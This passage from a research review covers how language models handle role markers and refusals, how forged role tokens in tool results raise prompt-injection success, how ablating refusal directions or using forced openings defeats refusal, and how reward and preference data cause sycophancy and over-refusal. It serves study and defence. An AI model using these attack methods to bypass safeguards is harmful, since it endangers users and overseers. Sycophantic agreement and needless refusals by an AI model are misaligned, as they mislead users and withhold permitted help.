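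But the improved model had learned another shortcut, which was to give authority to whatever came nearest the start. Adding a few harmless general sentences before the main instruction cut performance on one attack from 100% to below 50%. To rule out an effect of the sentences' meaning, Wang and colleagues inserted empty tokens instead. In a separate test, they changed only the position numbers that the network receives. In both cases, the system instruction lost authority as it moved farther from the start.

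Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in gpt-oss-20b, which had not gone through this fine-tuning. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system message 100 tokens in. The probe gave this message only about a 5% probability of being system text, but gave untagged text at the beginning close to 100%. Even when the system message came first, the probability fell quickly as the text went on. This may help explain why long system prompts become less effective.

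Developers almost always put system text first, so during training both the role tag and the position identify it, and a model can fit the data by learning either. Wang and colleagues suspect that pretraining leads models to favor position, because base models already treat the first tokens of a text specially and have seen few role tags. If they're right, this shortcut comes more from the training data than from an inability to represent roles.

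Their remedy uses position to mark the role. They leave the system tokens' position numbers unchanged and add a fixed gap, of 256 or 512, to the number of every token from the user message onwards. With a gap of 512, if the system text ends at position 8, the user message begins at 521 instead of 9. The order of the tokens within each message stays the same, and a user can't change the gap by writing different text.

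With the original training data, changing the position numbers raised the Llama model's score on the extraction attacks from 33% to 62%, a smaller improvement than the rise from 33% to 96% that came from swapped examples. Its score on attacks that try to make it grant access rose only from 33% to 37%, and its score on one of the four tests fell from 90% to 85%. Changing the position numbers also reduced the effect of inserting text before the main instruction. Training the delimiter tokens' embeddings made little difference.

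### When the tag itself is forged

These experiments assume that outsiders can't forge a role marker. Some common serving software lets them, because it converts text on a web page that spells out a marker into the real one, a single reserved token. Other settings encode the same characters as several ordinary tokens.

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) used this difference in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* to measure how much authority the token has apart from its text. They placed injections with forged markers in tool results and ran each one twice with identical text, once with reserved tokens and once with ordinary tokens. Because the ordinary encoding is longer, they also split some harmless words in the reserved version to make the token counts equal. The table gives attack success rates for both versions, and for a third that used plain words as role labels, on 400 cases in which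 the injected command called a harmful tool.

| Model | Reserved tokens | Same text, ordinary tokens | Plain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

Across both attack types, using reserved tokens instead of ordinary ones raised attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points on the last three models. The genuine token had far more influence on most of these models than an exact textual copy, so the claim that models ignore tags is too strong. Qwen3 8B comes closer to Ye and colleagues' account, since the marker's appearance accounted for most of the effect. It also seems to have needed its written reasoning to interpret the copy. Without that reasoning, success with ordinary tokens fell to 35.8%, while success with reserved tokens rose slightly.

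Zhan and colleagues then changed only the embedding at each marker's position. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack's success rate was still 96.1% with the embedding of a different reserved token, and it recovered fully, to 98.4%, with the embedding of the nearest ordinary token. It reached only 58.4% with the average embedding of the ordinary tokens that make up the marker's text. The marker's authority evidently comes from a region of embedding space, not from one particular vocabulary entry.

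Post-training appears to strengthen this authority. In each of three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned model had a stronger preference for the reserved marker, as measured by the models' scores for the attacker's tool and the user's tool. The base models already had some preference, but the tuned models had been trained on conversations in which the marker reliably indicated the start of a new message.

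Whether an outsider can use the marker depends on how the model is deployed. A standard setting in the Hugging Face software, which many developers use to run open models, encodes special tokens as ordinary text, but only if the model's configuration declares them special. Zhan and colleagues found that 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models don't declare the tokens that mark tool calls or tool results. On the models tested, forged markers built from those tokens gained 9.4 to 19.9 points from their reserved encoding.

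Closing that gap would remove an easy attack without retraining, but it would not change what the model has learned. When every reserved marker was encoded as ordinary text, an attacker who searched for substitutes still reached 92.2% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 98.0% without the defence. The best substitutes there were ordinary tokens with embeddings close to the reserved ones. A rotation like ASIDE's should make them less effective, because it would also turn their embeddings away from the genuine marker's.

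## Measurements of how refusal is computed

Researchers can study refusal with the same tools they use to study roles inside a model. They look for a direction in hidden-state space that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers, then change the hidden states along that direction to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of several chat models. They recorded the hidden states at the tokens just after the instruction, where the chat format closes the user's turn and opens the reply. For each layer and token position, they took the difference between the two averages:

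$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

This gave many candidate directions per model. They kept the one that worked best on separate validation prompts, meaning that removing it stopped refusals, adding it caused them, and other behaviour changed little.

Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, and the averages are $(4,5)$ for harmful instructions and $(1,1)$ for harmless ones. Then $r=(3,4)$, which has length 5, and the direction is $\hat r=(0.6,0.8)$. A harmful request with the hidden state $(5,5)$ has a component of $0.6\times5+0.8\times5=7$ along that direction. Removing the component gives

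$$(5,5)-7\,(0.6,0.8)=(0.8,-0.6),$$

which has no component along $\hat r$ and is otherwise the same. A harmless request at $(2,0)$ has a component of only 1.2. Adding $r$ moves it to $(5,4)$, where the component is 6.2.

If removing the component stops a model from refusing, refusal depended on something in that component. If adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, the component is enough to cause refusal. A probe can't establish either conclusion.

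Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the component at every layer and token made them refuse far less often and give unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

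That reply could mean that the direction represents danger, or that it makes the model decline and the model then makes up a reason. The original data can't show which is true, because the harmful instructions were also the ones the models refused. Some later work does not rely on labels of harm. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for instance, contrasts the prompts a model refused with those it did not.

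### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful instructions that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared hidden states at two tokens. At the last token of the instruction, the hidden states for accepted harmful instructions resembled those for refused harmful ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat format's closing tokens, they resembled those for accepted harmless ones. The models seemed to detect harm at the first position and determine whether to refuse by the second. Removing the tokens in between made the models refuse harmful instructions much less often.

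Pushing hidden states along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* therefore adds a question to each instruction, asking whether the instruction could cause harm. The model should answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For harmless instructions, pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

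The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction is more than a signal to refuse, since such a signal would be unlikely to produce "Certainly". The second is weaker evidence because refusals can begin with "No", so the refusal direction may have favoured that word regardless of the model's judgment.

Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the model still internally represented the request as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also barely changed its representation of harm. In these cases the model represents the harm but doesn't refuse, much like the models that detected an injection and followed it anyway. Wei and colleagues' mismatched generalisation predicts this pattern.

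However, the harmfulness direction can reflect which token ends the instruction rather than harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured such a direction in models from 75 pretraining runs, also at the last token of the instruction, and in 71 of them the readings depended largely on which token that was. A prompt ending in a question mark might get a different score from one ending in a full stop, even if they ask for the same thing. Readings of harm at that position are therefore less trustworthy without a control for the final token, though this doesn't refute the test with the added question.

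*HARC* (2026) treats the two directions as separate and introduces a fine-tuning method intended to couple them in both the prompt and the response.

### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off, but not that it is the only direction that can do so. Suppose a model refuses when two signals add up to more than 5, and a harmful request gives each of them a value of 3. Removing either signal stops the refusal, and adding 6 to either one makes the model refuse a harmless request, so either signal would pass both tests for being the refusal direction.

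Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models using gradient descent rather than averages of hidden states. They looked for directions that cause refusal when added and that, when removed, stop refusal without changing replies to harmless requests. They found cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions, in which any mixture of the basis directions with positive weights had the same effects.

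Perpendicular directions in a cone may still belong to one mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, a second one perpendicular to it became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. So they then searched for pairs in which removing one direction left the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. They found several, though those found later were less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together made more harmful requests succeed, and removing four or more had a greater effect than removing Arditi and colleagues' direction.

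This is the best evidence against a single mechanism, but the researchers acknowledge a weakness. They optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which they had produced by manipulating the original refusal direction, so the search may have missed mechanisms that lead to other kinds of refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests beyond a model's abilities, questions too vague to answer, and harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to the rest.

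Yet pushing along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. At the main test strength, each one made Gemma refuse 92–100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93–100% of those it should answer. Differences would be hard to see with rates this close to 100%, but Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at lower strengths. The directions differed more in how the model refused. One made it stress that it isn't human, while another produced short expressions of confusion.

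On a pool of prompts from all the categories, removing a direction computed from one category stopped at most 14.1% of Gemma's refusals, while removing one computed from a mixture of all 11 stopped 81.1%. The corresponding figures were 39.1% and 69.5% for Llama 3 8B, and 73.5% and 87.1% for Qwen 7B. Removing a single direction can therefore stop most refusals if the direction is computed from a broad enough sample. But removing the direction for core safety refusals stopped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals on this pool, which is hard to reconcile with Joad and colleagues' statement that removing it makes safety refusals collapse.

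Most of these findings are consistent with the 2024 experiments but contradict the stronger reading that refusal has only one internal cause. Findings conflict on whether refusal directions differ by category of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions were fairly consistent across categories, while harmfulness directions varied. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, an informal research update on models of about 9 billion parameters, reports two almost perpendicular refusal directions for two kinds of harm. It acknowledges that its evidence does not yet prove that the two directions have different causes.

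### Redundant features

A direction can also be a combination of smaller features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features, chosen from thousands it has learned. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why distinct directions act alike. The directions shared a core set of features, and each also had features tied to a particular topic or style.

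Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched for features that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B need in order to refuse. They started with the features closest to the refusal direction and discarded those with little influence on the start of the reply. When they removed the remaining features, Llama answered about 600 of 861 harmful prompts. It answered none when they instead removed the same number of randomly chosen active features.

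Many of the features that seemed essential were initially inactive. When Prakash and colleagues removed only the active ones, the number of prompts that Llama answered fell to 372, and the number that Gemma answered fell from about 280 to 103. They concluded that some features stay inactive until removing earlier ones activates them, and that they then help preserve the refusal.

Calling these features a backup safety mechanism may be an overstatement. In Llama, 74% of them became active once the others were removed, and nearly all of those did so at the first token of the sequence. The hidden state there can't contain anything about the request, because it depends only on that token, so the features must have been responding to the intervention. They could still affect refusal, because later tokens' hidden states depend on the first token, but they weren't detecting harm a second time. The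 features' descriptions don't establish what they do, either. Some relate to harm or uncertainty, but about 31% of those in Llama concern punctuation and programming syntax.

Because of redundancy, a component may contribute to refusal when the model runs normally even if removing it in an experiment changes nothing.

### Refusal in models that reason first

When a model writes out its reasoning, whether it refuses can be settled during that reasoning, long after the prompt ends. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested this on four open models with 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. They generated five chains of reasoning for each prompt and five final answers for each chain. If refusal were settled before the reasoning began, answers from different chains would vary no more than answers from the same chain. In all four models, fixing the chain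 made the answers much more consistent, and in gpt-oss-20b the chain almost completely determined whether the model refused.

Yamaguchi and colleagues measured when a model's reasoning settles whether it will refuse. They took prompts on which the reasoning clearly mattered and regenerated the rest of the reply after each sentence. In a version of Llama 8B that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled the outcome. On one prompt, compliance was almost full when the opening treated the request as the model's own puzzle, but the model refused every time when the opening described somebody else asking. In gpt-oss-20b, which was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome became settled more gradually.

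Removing a refusal direction made all four models comply more often, but less reliably than in models that answer immediately. It also typically cut scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30%. Refusal in these models seems to be harder to separate from their other abilities.

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (ICML 2026) identifies three directions in the larger gpt-oss-120b. The first reflects harmfulness before the model starts reasoning. Pushing along it changed behaviour smoothly until strong pushes damaged the model's abilities. The second, the usual refusal direction, best separated the two classes of prompt, but pushing along it caused endless deliberation. The third, called mismatch, reflects how well the reasoning fits the prompt. Pushing it one way made the model comply abruptly, while pushing it the other way made its reasoning repetitive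 and full of self-doubt.

The study interprets mismatch as a control on whether reasoning can override the model's initial assessment of harm. That would help explain Ye and colleagues' jailbreak with imitated reasoning, since a model that relies on the forged reasoning would override its own assessment of the request. But the evidence comes from one model, and no one has tested the connection to the jailbreak. The result for the refusal direction agrees with Balp-Straffon and colleagues' finding that, in instruction conflicts, the direction that best separated two outcomes had little effect on them.

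### Continuation heads and safety heads

A few attention heads, which are smaller units than layers, might account for much of a model's refusal behavior. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, compared two versions of a harmful prompt on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Both contained a phrase that invites the model to continue. The models usually refused when the phrase was inside the user's message, but complied much more often when it came after the end of that message.

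To find the heads responsible, the team copied the output of one head at a time from the second version into the first and measured the change in the model's predictions. They then turned off the most influential heads during the jailbreak. They called a head a safety head if turning it off raised the attack success rate, and a continuation head if turning it off lowered the rate. Finally, they multiplied the outputs of selected heads by five. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 2 on three sets of harmful instructions.

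| Change to Llama 2 7B Chat | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Three safety heads amplified | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Three continuation heads amplified | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |

Deng and colleagues had sorted the heads by their effect on attack success, so the directions of these changes aren't surprising. A more informative test compares the identified heads with random ones, using a related method that strengthens safety heads relative to continuation heads. This method lowered attack success on JailbreakBench from 26% to 11% with the identified heads, but only to 24% with random heads.

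The safety heads had different functions in the two models. Deng and colleagues tested them using Zhao and colleagues' question about harm. Silencing the heads in Llama cut the share of harmful instructions it identified from 89.0% to 51.5%, which suggests that they help it recognise harm. Silencing them in Qwen had no effect, but amplifying them cut the share from 97.1% to 44.6%, probably because the model began to refuse instead of answering the question. Findings about how one model computes refusal may therefore not apply well to another.

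Deng and colleagues attribute the continuation heads to pretraining and the safety heads to alignment training. This is plausible and resembles Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives. But they examined only aligned models, so Deng and colleagues couldn't check whether the continuation heads had the same effect before alignment.

### How a forced opening prevents refusal

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) did include base models. Its attack makes the model's reply start with a few words of agreement, which reduced Qwen 2.5 1.5B's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The forced words come after the prompt, so they can't change any of the prompt's hidden states. The model complied even though those hidden states encoded the harm. A probe for harm at the last prompt token produced an average score of 0.975 on the requests that the model now answered, compared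 with 0.055 on harmless ones.

Kwon then tried to restore refusal by replacing the hidden state at the start of the reply with an average from harmful prompts. This brought refusals back to 100%, but so did an average from harmless prompts. Any large disturbance interrupted the text the model was generating, and the model defaulted to refusing.

A smaller change, adding the harm direction over the first half of the reply, restored refusal in 42% of cases, about as many as adding it over the whole reply. Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it at a single opening token restored 9%. This agrees with shallow alignment, except that the critical stretch is several tokens long. Kwon also took the average difference between the model's states when it refuses normally and its states under the attack. Adding this richer signal over the first half restored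 refusal on 74% of new prompts, while a random change of the same size restored none.

The most useful experiment on origins blocked attention from the early part of the reply to the forced opening. In the aligned model, this raised refusals from 3% to 24%, whereas blocking the same amount of attention to other tokens gave a refusal rate of 1%. In the base model, the same block cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. A 7-billion-parameter base model gave similar results. The opening's influence on the rest of the reply therefore comes mostly from a general tendency to continue text, which the model acquired in pretraining. Safety training added a tendency to fall back on refusal when that influence is blocked.

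Kwon also silenced every attention head in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, one at a time, and refusal never dropped. Deng and colleagues did change attack success by silencing single heads, but their models were under attack and closer to complying. Kwon's model was refusing ordinary harmful requests every time, so its tendency to refuse could have weakened without any visible change. No one has tested whether single heads matter in both settings on the same model.

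### Danger, grammar and wording

*The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, an online post, argues that the measured direction tracks the grammatical form of requests. Its author wrote 20 sets of four sentences. Each set has a command and a statement about a dangerous subject, and a command and a statement about a harmless one. In one set, the commands ask for a tutorial on making a bomb or a candle, and the statements describe bombs or candles. Across nine models, whether a sentence was a command or a statement affected the reading along this direction about eight times as much as whether its subject was dangerous or harmless.

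The post's result is weak evidence about the refusal direction that other researchers use. Its direction came from pairs of phrases that typically open a refusal or an agreement, with hidden states averaged over whole sentences. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful and harmless instructions, so a contrast between commands and statements couldn't account for most of the difference they found. The post also doesn't test whether changing the form of a sentence changes what a model refuses, and some of its models were base models that rarely refuse anything.

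Kwon tested whether models refuse requests because they contain alarming words. Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused every harmful request, with or without such words. That left no room to see whether the words made refusal more likely, so Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2 1.7B, which refuses less consistently. It refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words and 59% of those without. Wording mattered more for harmless requests. Qwen refused 59% of those that sounded dangerous and 8% of ordinary ones, although the two groups came from different datasets and may have differed in other ways. Overall, whether a request is harmful seems to affect refusal in these models more than its vocabulary does, but vocabulary explains a good deal of their over-refusal.

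### From changing refusal to explaining it

Most of the detailed work uses models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the hidden states and enough computing power to run thousands of tests. The 72-billion-parameter model that Arditi and colleagues studied and gpt-oss-120b are exceptions. Model size can change the results. When Kwon tried the forced opening on the aligned 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the model still refused 24% of harmful requests, and blocking attention to the opening no longer clearly restored refusal.

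Many studies also use a narrow range of prompts. They take harmful requests from AdvBench, a set of blunt one-line demands, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday tasks. A direction that separates the two sets may reflect their style as well as harm. Kwon's probe gave AdvBench requests an average score of 0.97, but gave unsafe requests with different phrasing only 0.49. Training the probe on more varied harmful requests made it flag 64% of the harmless requests that sound alarming, up from 12%.

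Even a successful intervention may put a model into a state that no ordinary text produces. To check for this, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for additions to a prompt that would suppress one of their independent directions. They found additions that did, and 36% of the resulting prompts got past refusal. Text can therefore suppress that direction, but this doesn't show that ordinary refusals depend on it.

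Kwon used a weaker forced opening to get closer to the model's normal decision. The model then refused 41 harmful requests and answered 29. A probe using the full hidden state predicted refusal with an AUROC of about 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single direction. But pushing the hidden states along a direction that separated refused from answered requests restored no refusals under the full attack.

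## Experiments on preference data and rewards

Measurements inside a finished model can show how it computes a refusal, but not which part of its training produced that behavior. To find out, researchers examine the comparisons and rewards used in post-training. Much of their work concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because of this problem. Sycophancy differs from treating data as instructions and from over-refusing, but research on it shows in the most detail how a flawed reward leads to flawed model behavior.

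### From comparisons to a policy

Errors can arise at each step of RLHF. Raters may prefer a response for a bad reason, such as flattery. The reward model may generalise incorrectly from sound comparisons. Reinforcement learning then makes the policy (the model being trained) favour whatever the reward model scores too highly.

Suppose a user states something false, and the model can either agree or correct it. The reference model agrees 20% of the time. A correction deserves one point more than agreement, but the reward model overvalues agreement by 1.5 points, so agreement scores 0.5 points higher. By the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, the trained model's odds of agreeing are

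$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\,e^{0.5/\beta}.$$

With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 1, the model agrees 29% of the time. Agreement rises to 40% at $\beta=0.5$ and 97% at $\beta=0.1$, although the reward model's error stays the same. If the reward model overvalued agreement by only 0.8 points, corrections would still score higher, and training at $\beta=0.1$ would cut agreement to 3%. The bias increases sycophancy only when it outweighs the reward for being right.

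Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general version. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Ideal RLHF changes the probability of agreement by

$$\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(A(x,y),\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big).$$

Because of the exponential, a few overrated responses can affect training more than the average score does. Suppose corrections always score 0, while 99% of agreeing responses score −0.1 and the other 1% score 1. Agreement has the lower average score, and training at $\beta=1$ makes it slightly rarer, but training at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of agreement by about 220.

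Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement when a user presses for a wrong answer to a factual question. For each prompt, they generated and scored 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then sampled several responses from a fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest score, a simple substitute for reinforcement learning. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others.

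The selection rule nearly guarantees that result, although the team had measured the reward model's preference on a different model's responses. The 30–40% figure is more informative because it means these reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so RLHF needn't make a model more sycophantic overall. In this case, however, a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the fine-tuned version.

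Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that prevents the increase, a fixed amount subtracted from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false claim. In the example above, subtracting 0.5 points would return agreement to 20%. They haven't tested the correction in training, and it would require a reliable way to detect agreement.

### What raters prefer

The usual explanation for sycophancy goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They described pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset using 23 features and fitted a logistic regression to predict which response the rater chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. All else equal, raters also preferred truthful responses.

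But agreement is often appropriate, because the user may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge how valid users' claims were and how far each response agreed with them. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more than the other, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

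| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

These results count against a general human preference for flattery and suggest that how developers collect comparisons matters. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who do so are more likely to reward agreement with their own mistakes. The figures for invalid moral claims fit this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

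A small preference in the data can still have a large effect. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a ratio of about 1.43. If a reward model turned that ratio into a fixed bonus for agreement, ideal RLHF with $\beta=0.1$ would raise the ratio to the tenth power, multiplying the odds of agreement by about 35. The audit didn't include training reward models, so it doesn't show whether they learn such a bonus.

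In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models using a language model as the judge instead of human raters. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For each value, they had Claude Opus write one grading rubric that prioritised it and another that prioritised its opposite. Some of the rubrics equated the value with agreement. For example, the rubric that prioritised social harmony rewarded responses that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong.

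After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Llama 3.2 3B, the models trained to prioritise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics. The gap had been 0.3 points at step 10. With randomly chosen values, the effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The bias came from how the rubrics defined a good response, not from rater error. A change at deployment had a larger effect. Placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models.

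### Which stage of training is responsible

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preference training creates sycophancy by running three benchmarks on every major training stage of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tulu 3 8B. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

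That percentage makes the earlier stages look more important than they are. On one benchmark, a model with no bias towards the user would score 50%, not zero. Tulu 3 scored 72.1% there as a base model, 84.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.0% after preference training. Measured from the 50% baseline, 83% of the bias found after preference training was present before that stage, and more than half was present in the base model. Yang and colleagues also point out that other language models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Preference training may therefore have influenced the results as early as supervised fine-tuning.

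Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) got a very different result for Olmo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected to the answer in one of 11 ways. Olmo 3 7B abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after direct preference optimisation. On Yang and colleagues' closest benchmark, direct preference optimisation raised the rate only from 60.5% to 63.8%.

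Yang and colleagues pressured the model with rebuttals that escalate to justifications and citations, while Blank and colleagues used one-line objections. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that the type of pressure matters. Across 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, every base model deferred to claims in its prompt. Every post-trained model dropped answers when the user objected, but base models largely did not. Deference to claims therefore seems to come from pretraining, and giving in to objections from post-training. Rebuttals that argue for a wrong answer probably test both.

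### Sycophancy from neutral-looking data

Blank and colleagues then changed the preference data. For about half of Olmo 3's pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. On the same test of objections, the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the team swapped the labels, making the smaller model's responses the chosen ones, the rate was 0.6%.

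When the training was repeated with 15 pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy rate. This fits direct preference optimisation, in which the implied reward is a log-ratio of probabilities. If one teacher writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is how much more likely the first teacher was than the second to write the text.

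Almost nothing in the pairs looks sycophantic. Only 11 conversations in the dataset include a user correcting a fact, usually to ask for an update the model had missed. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was chosen 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an internal measure linked most closely to sycophancy didn't reduce it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also failed to locate the signal in the data. This weakens another of Yang and colleagues' arguments, that the datasets with the strongest internal signs of sycophancy all belong to supervised fine-tuning. Scoring datasets one at a time could miss a signal that exists only in the contrast between two teachers.

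These experiments help separate faults in the method from faults in the data. Biased raters can't explain the effect of the Qwen pairs, because nobody compared the individual responses. The method alone can't explain it either, since the same method with the labels swapped nearly eliminated the behaviour. Sycophancy fell slightly on Tulu 3, whose original preference data drew on many models.

The method lets unintended differences between teachers reach the model. Six other objectives that contrast chosen and rejected responses had at least as large an effect, while supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half the increase. Blank and colleagues suggest keeping the method but changing the data by choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy.

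### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Refusal adds a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, both of which developers want to reward. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this conflict by telling raters to put helpfulness first when labelling InstructGPT's training data. A developer who also wants refusals has to combine both goals into the single number that a reward model returns.

Suppose a full answer scores 2 points for helpfulness minus 10 times the estimated chance that it will cause harm. A refusal scores 0, and the reference model answers half the time. If the estimated chance of harm is 15%, answering scores 0.5, and a model trained with ideal RLHF at $\beta=0.1$ answers 99.3% of the time. If the estimate is 25%, answering scores −0.5, and the model refuses 99.3% of the time. For requests near the 20% threshold, a modest error in estimating harm can therefore switch the model from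 almost always answering to almost always refusing, or the reverse. Increasing the penalty for harm lowers the threshold, which prevents some harmful answers but causes more over-refusal.

This kind of trade-off appears in practice. For example, Ma and colleagues' training made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct much safer in multi-turn conversations but doubled its over-refusal rate on one benchmark. Better judgement of individual requests would reduce both unsafe responses and over-refusals, so the conflict is only partly about how to weight safety against helpfulness.

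### How refusal data causes over-refusal

Harmful requests in the training data also contain ordinary words, and a model may learn to refuse because of those words. The share of refusals among similar requests therefore matters more than the share in the whole dataset. Suppose a word appears in 100 training requests paired with refusals and 5 paired with answers. A model that could use only this word to decide would minimise its training loss by refusing about 95% of the time. Adding 100 harmless requests that contain the word, each with a proper answer, would reduce that to 49%.

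*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) looked for such cues by having GPT-4o remove the explicitly harmful words from training requests, leaving what the study calls refusal triggers. In the models' hidden states, harmless requests that the models refused lay closer to these triggers than those they answered. This suggests that models can learn to refuse in response to the harmless parts of harmful requests, although similar wording could produce the closeness without causing the refusals.

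The form of the refusals may matter too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined 256 examples from an existing safety dataset and found that most of the refusals begin with a refusal statement and then give the reason. A model trained to answer in this order refuses before it has written the reason. If the reason turns out not to apply, the model's tendency to continue a refusal makes it hard to reverse.

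### Rewarding a safe answer

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) bases the reward on the content of the reply, whereas refusal training teaches the model to decide whether to answer the request at all. The model first learns from examples that reason about safety policies. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards help, including indirect help such as a safer alternative. For a question about a dangerous chemical reaction, the best reply might explain the general principle and leave out the quantities.

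In the earlier example, the model could only answer fully or refuse. A partial answer that earned 1 point for helpfulness and carried a 2% chance of harm would score 0.8, which is higher than the score for a full answer or a refusal at both estimates of risk. A small change in the estimate would then no longer make the model switch between answering and refusing.

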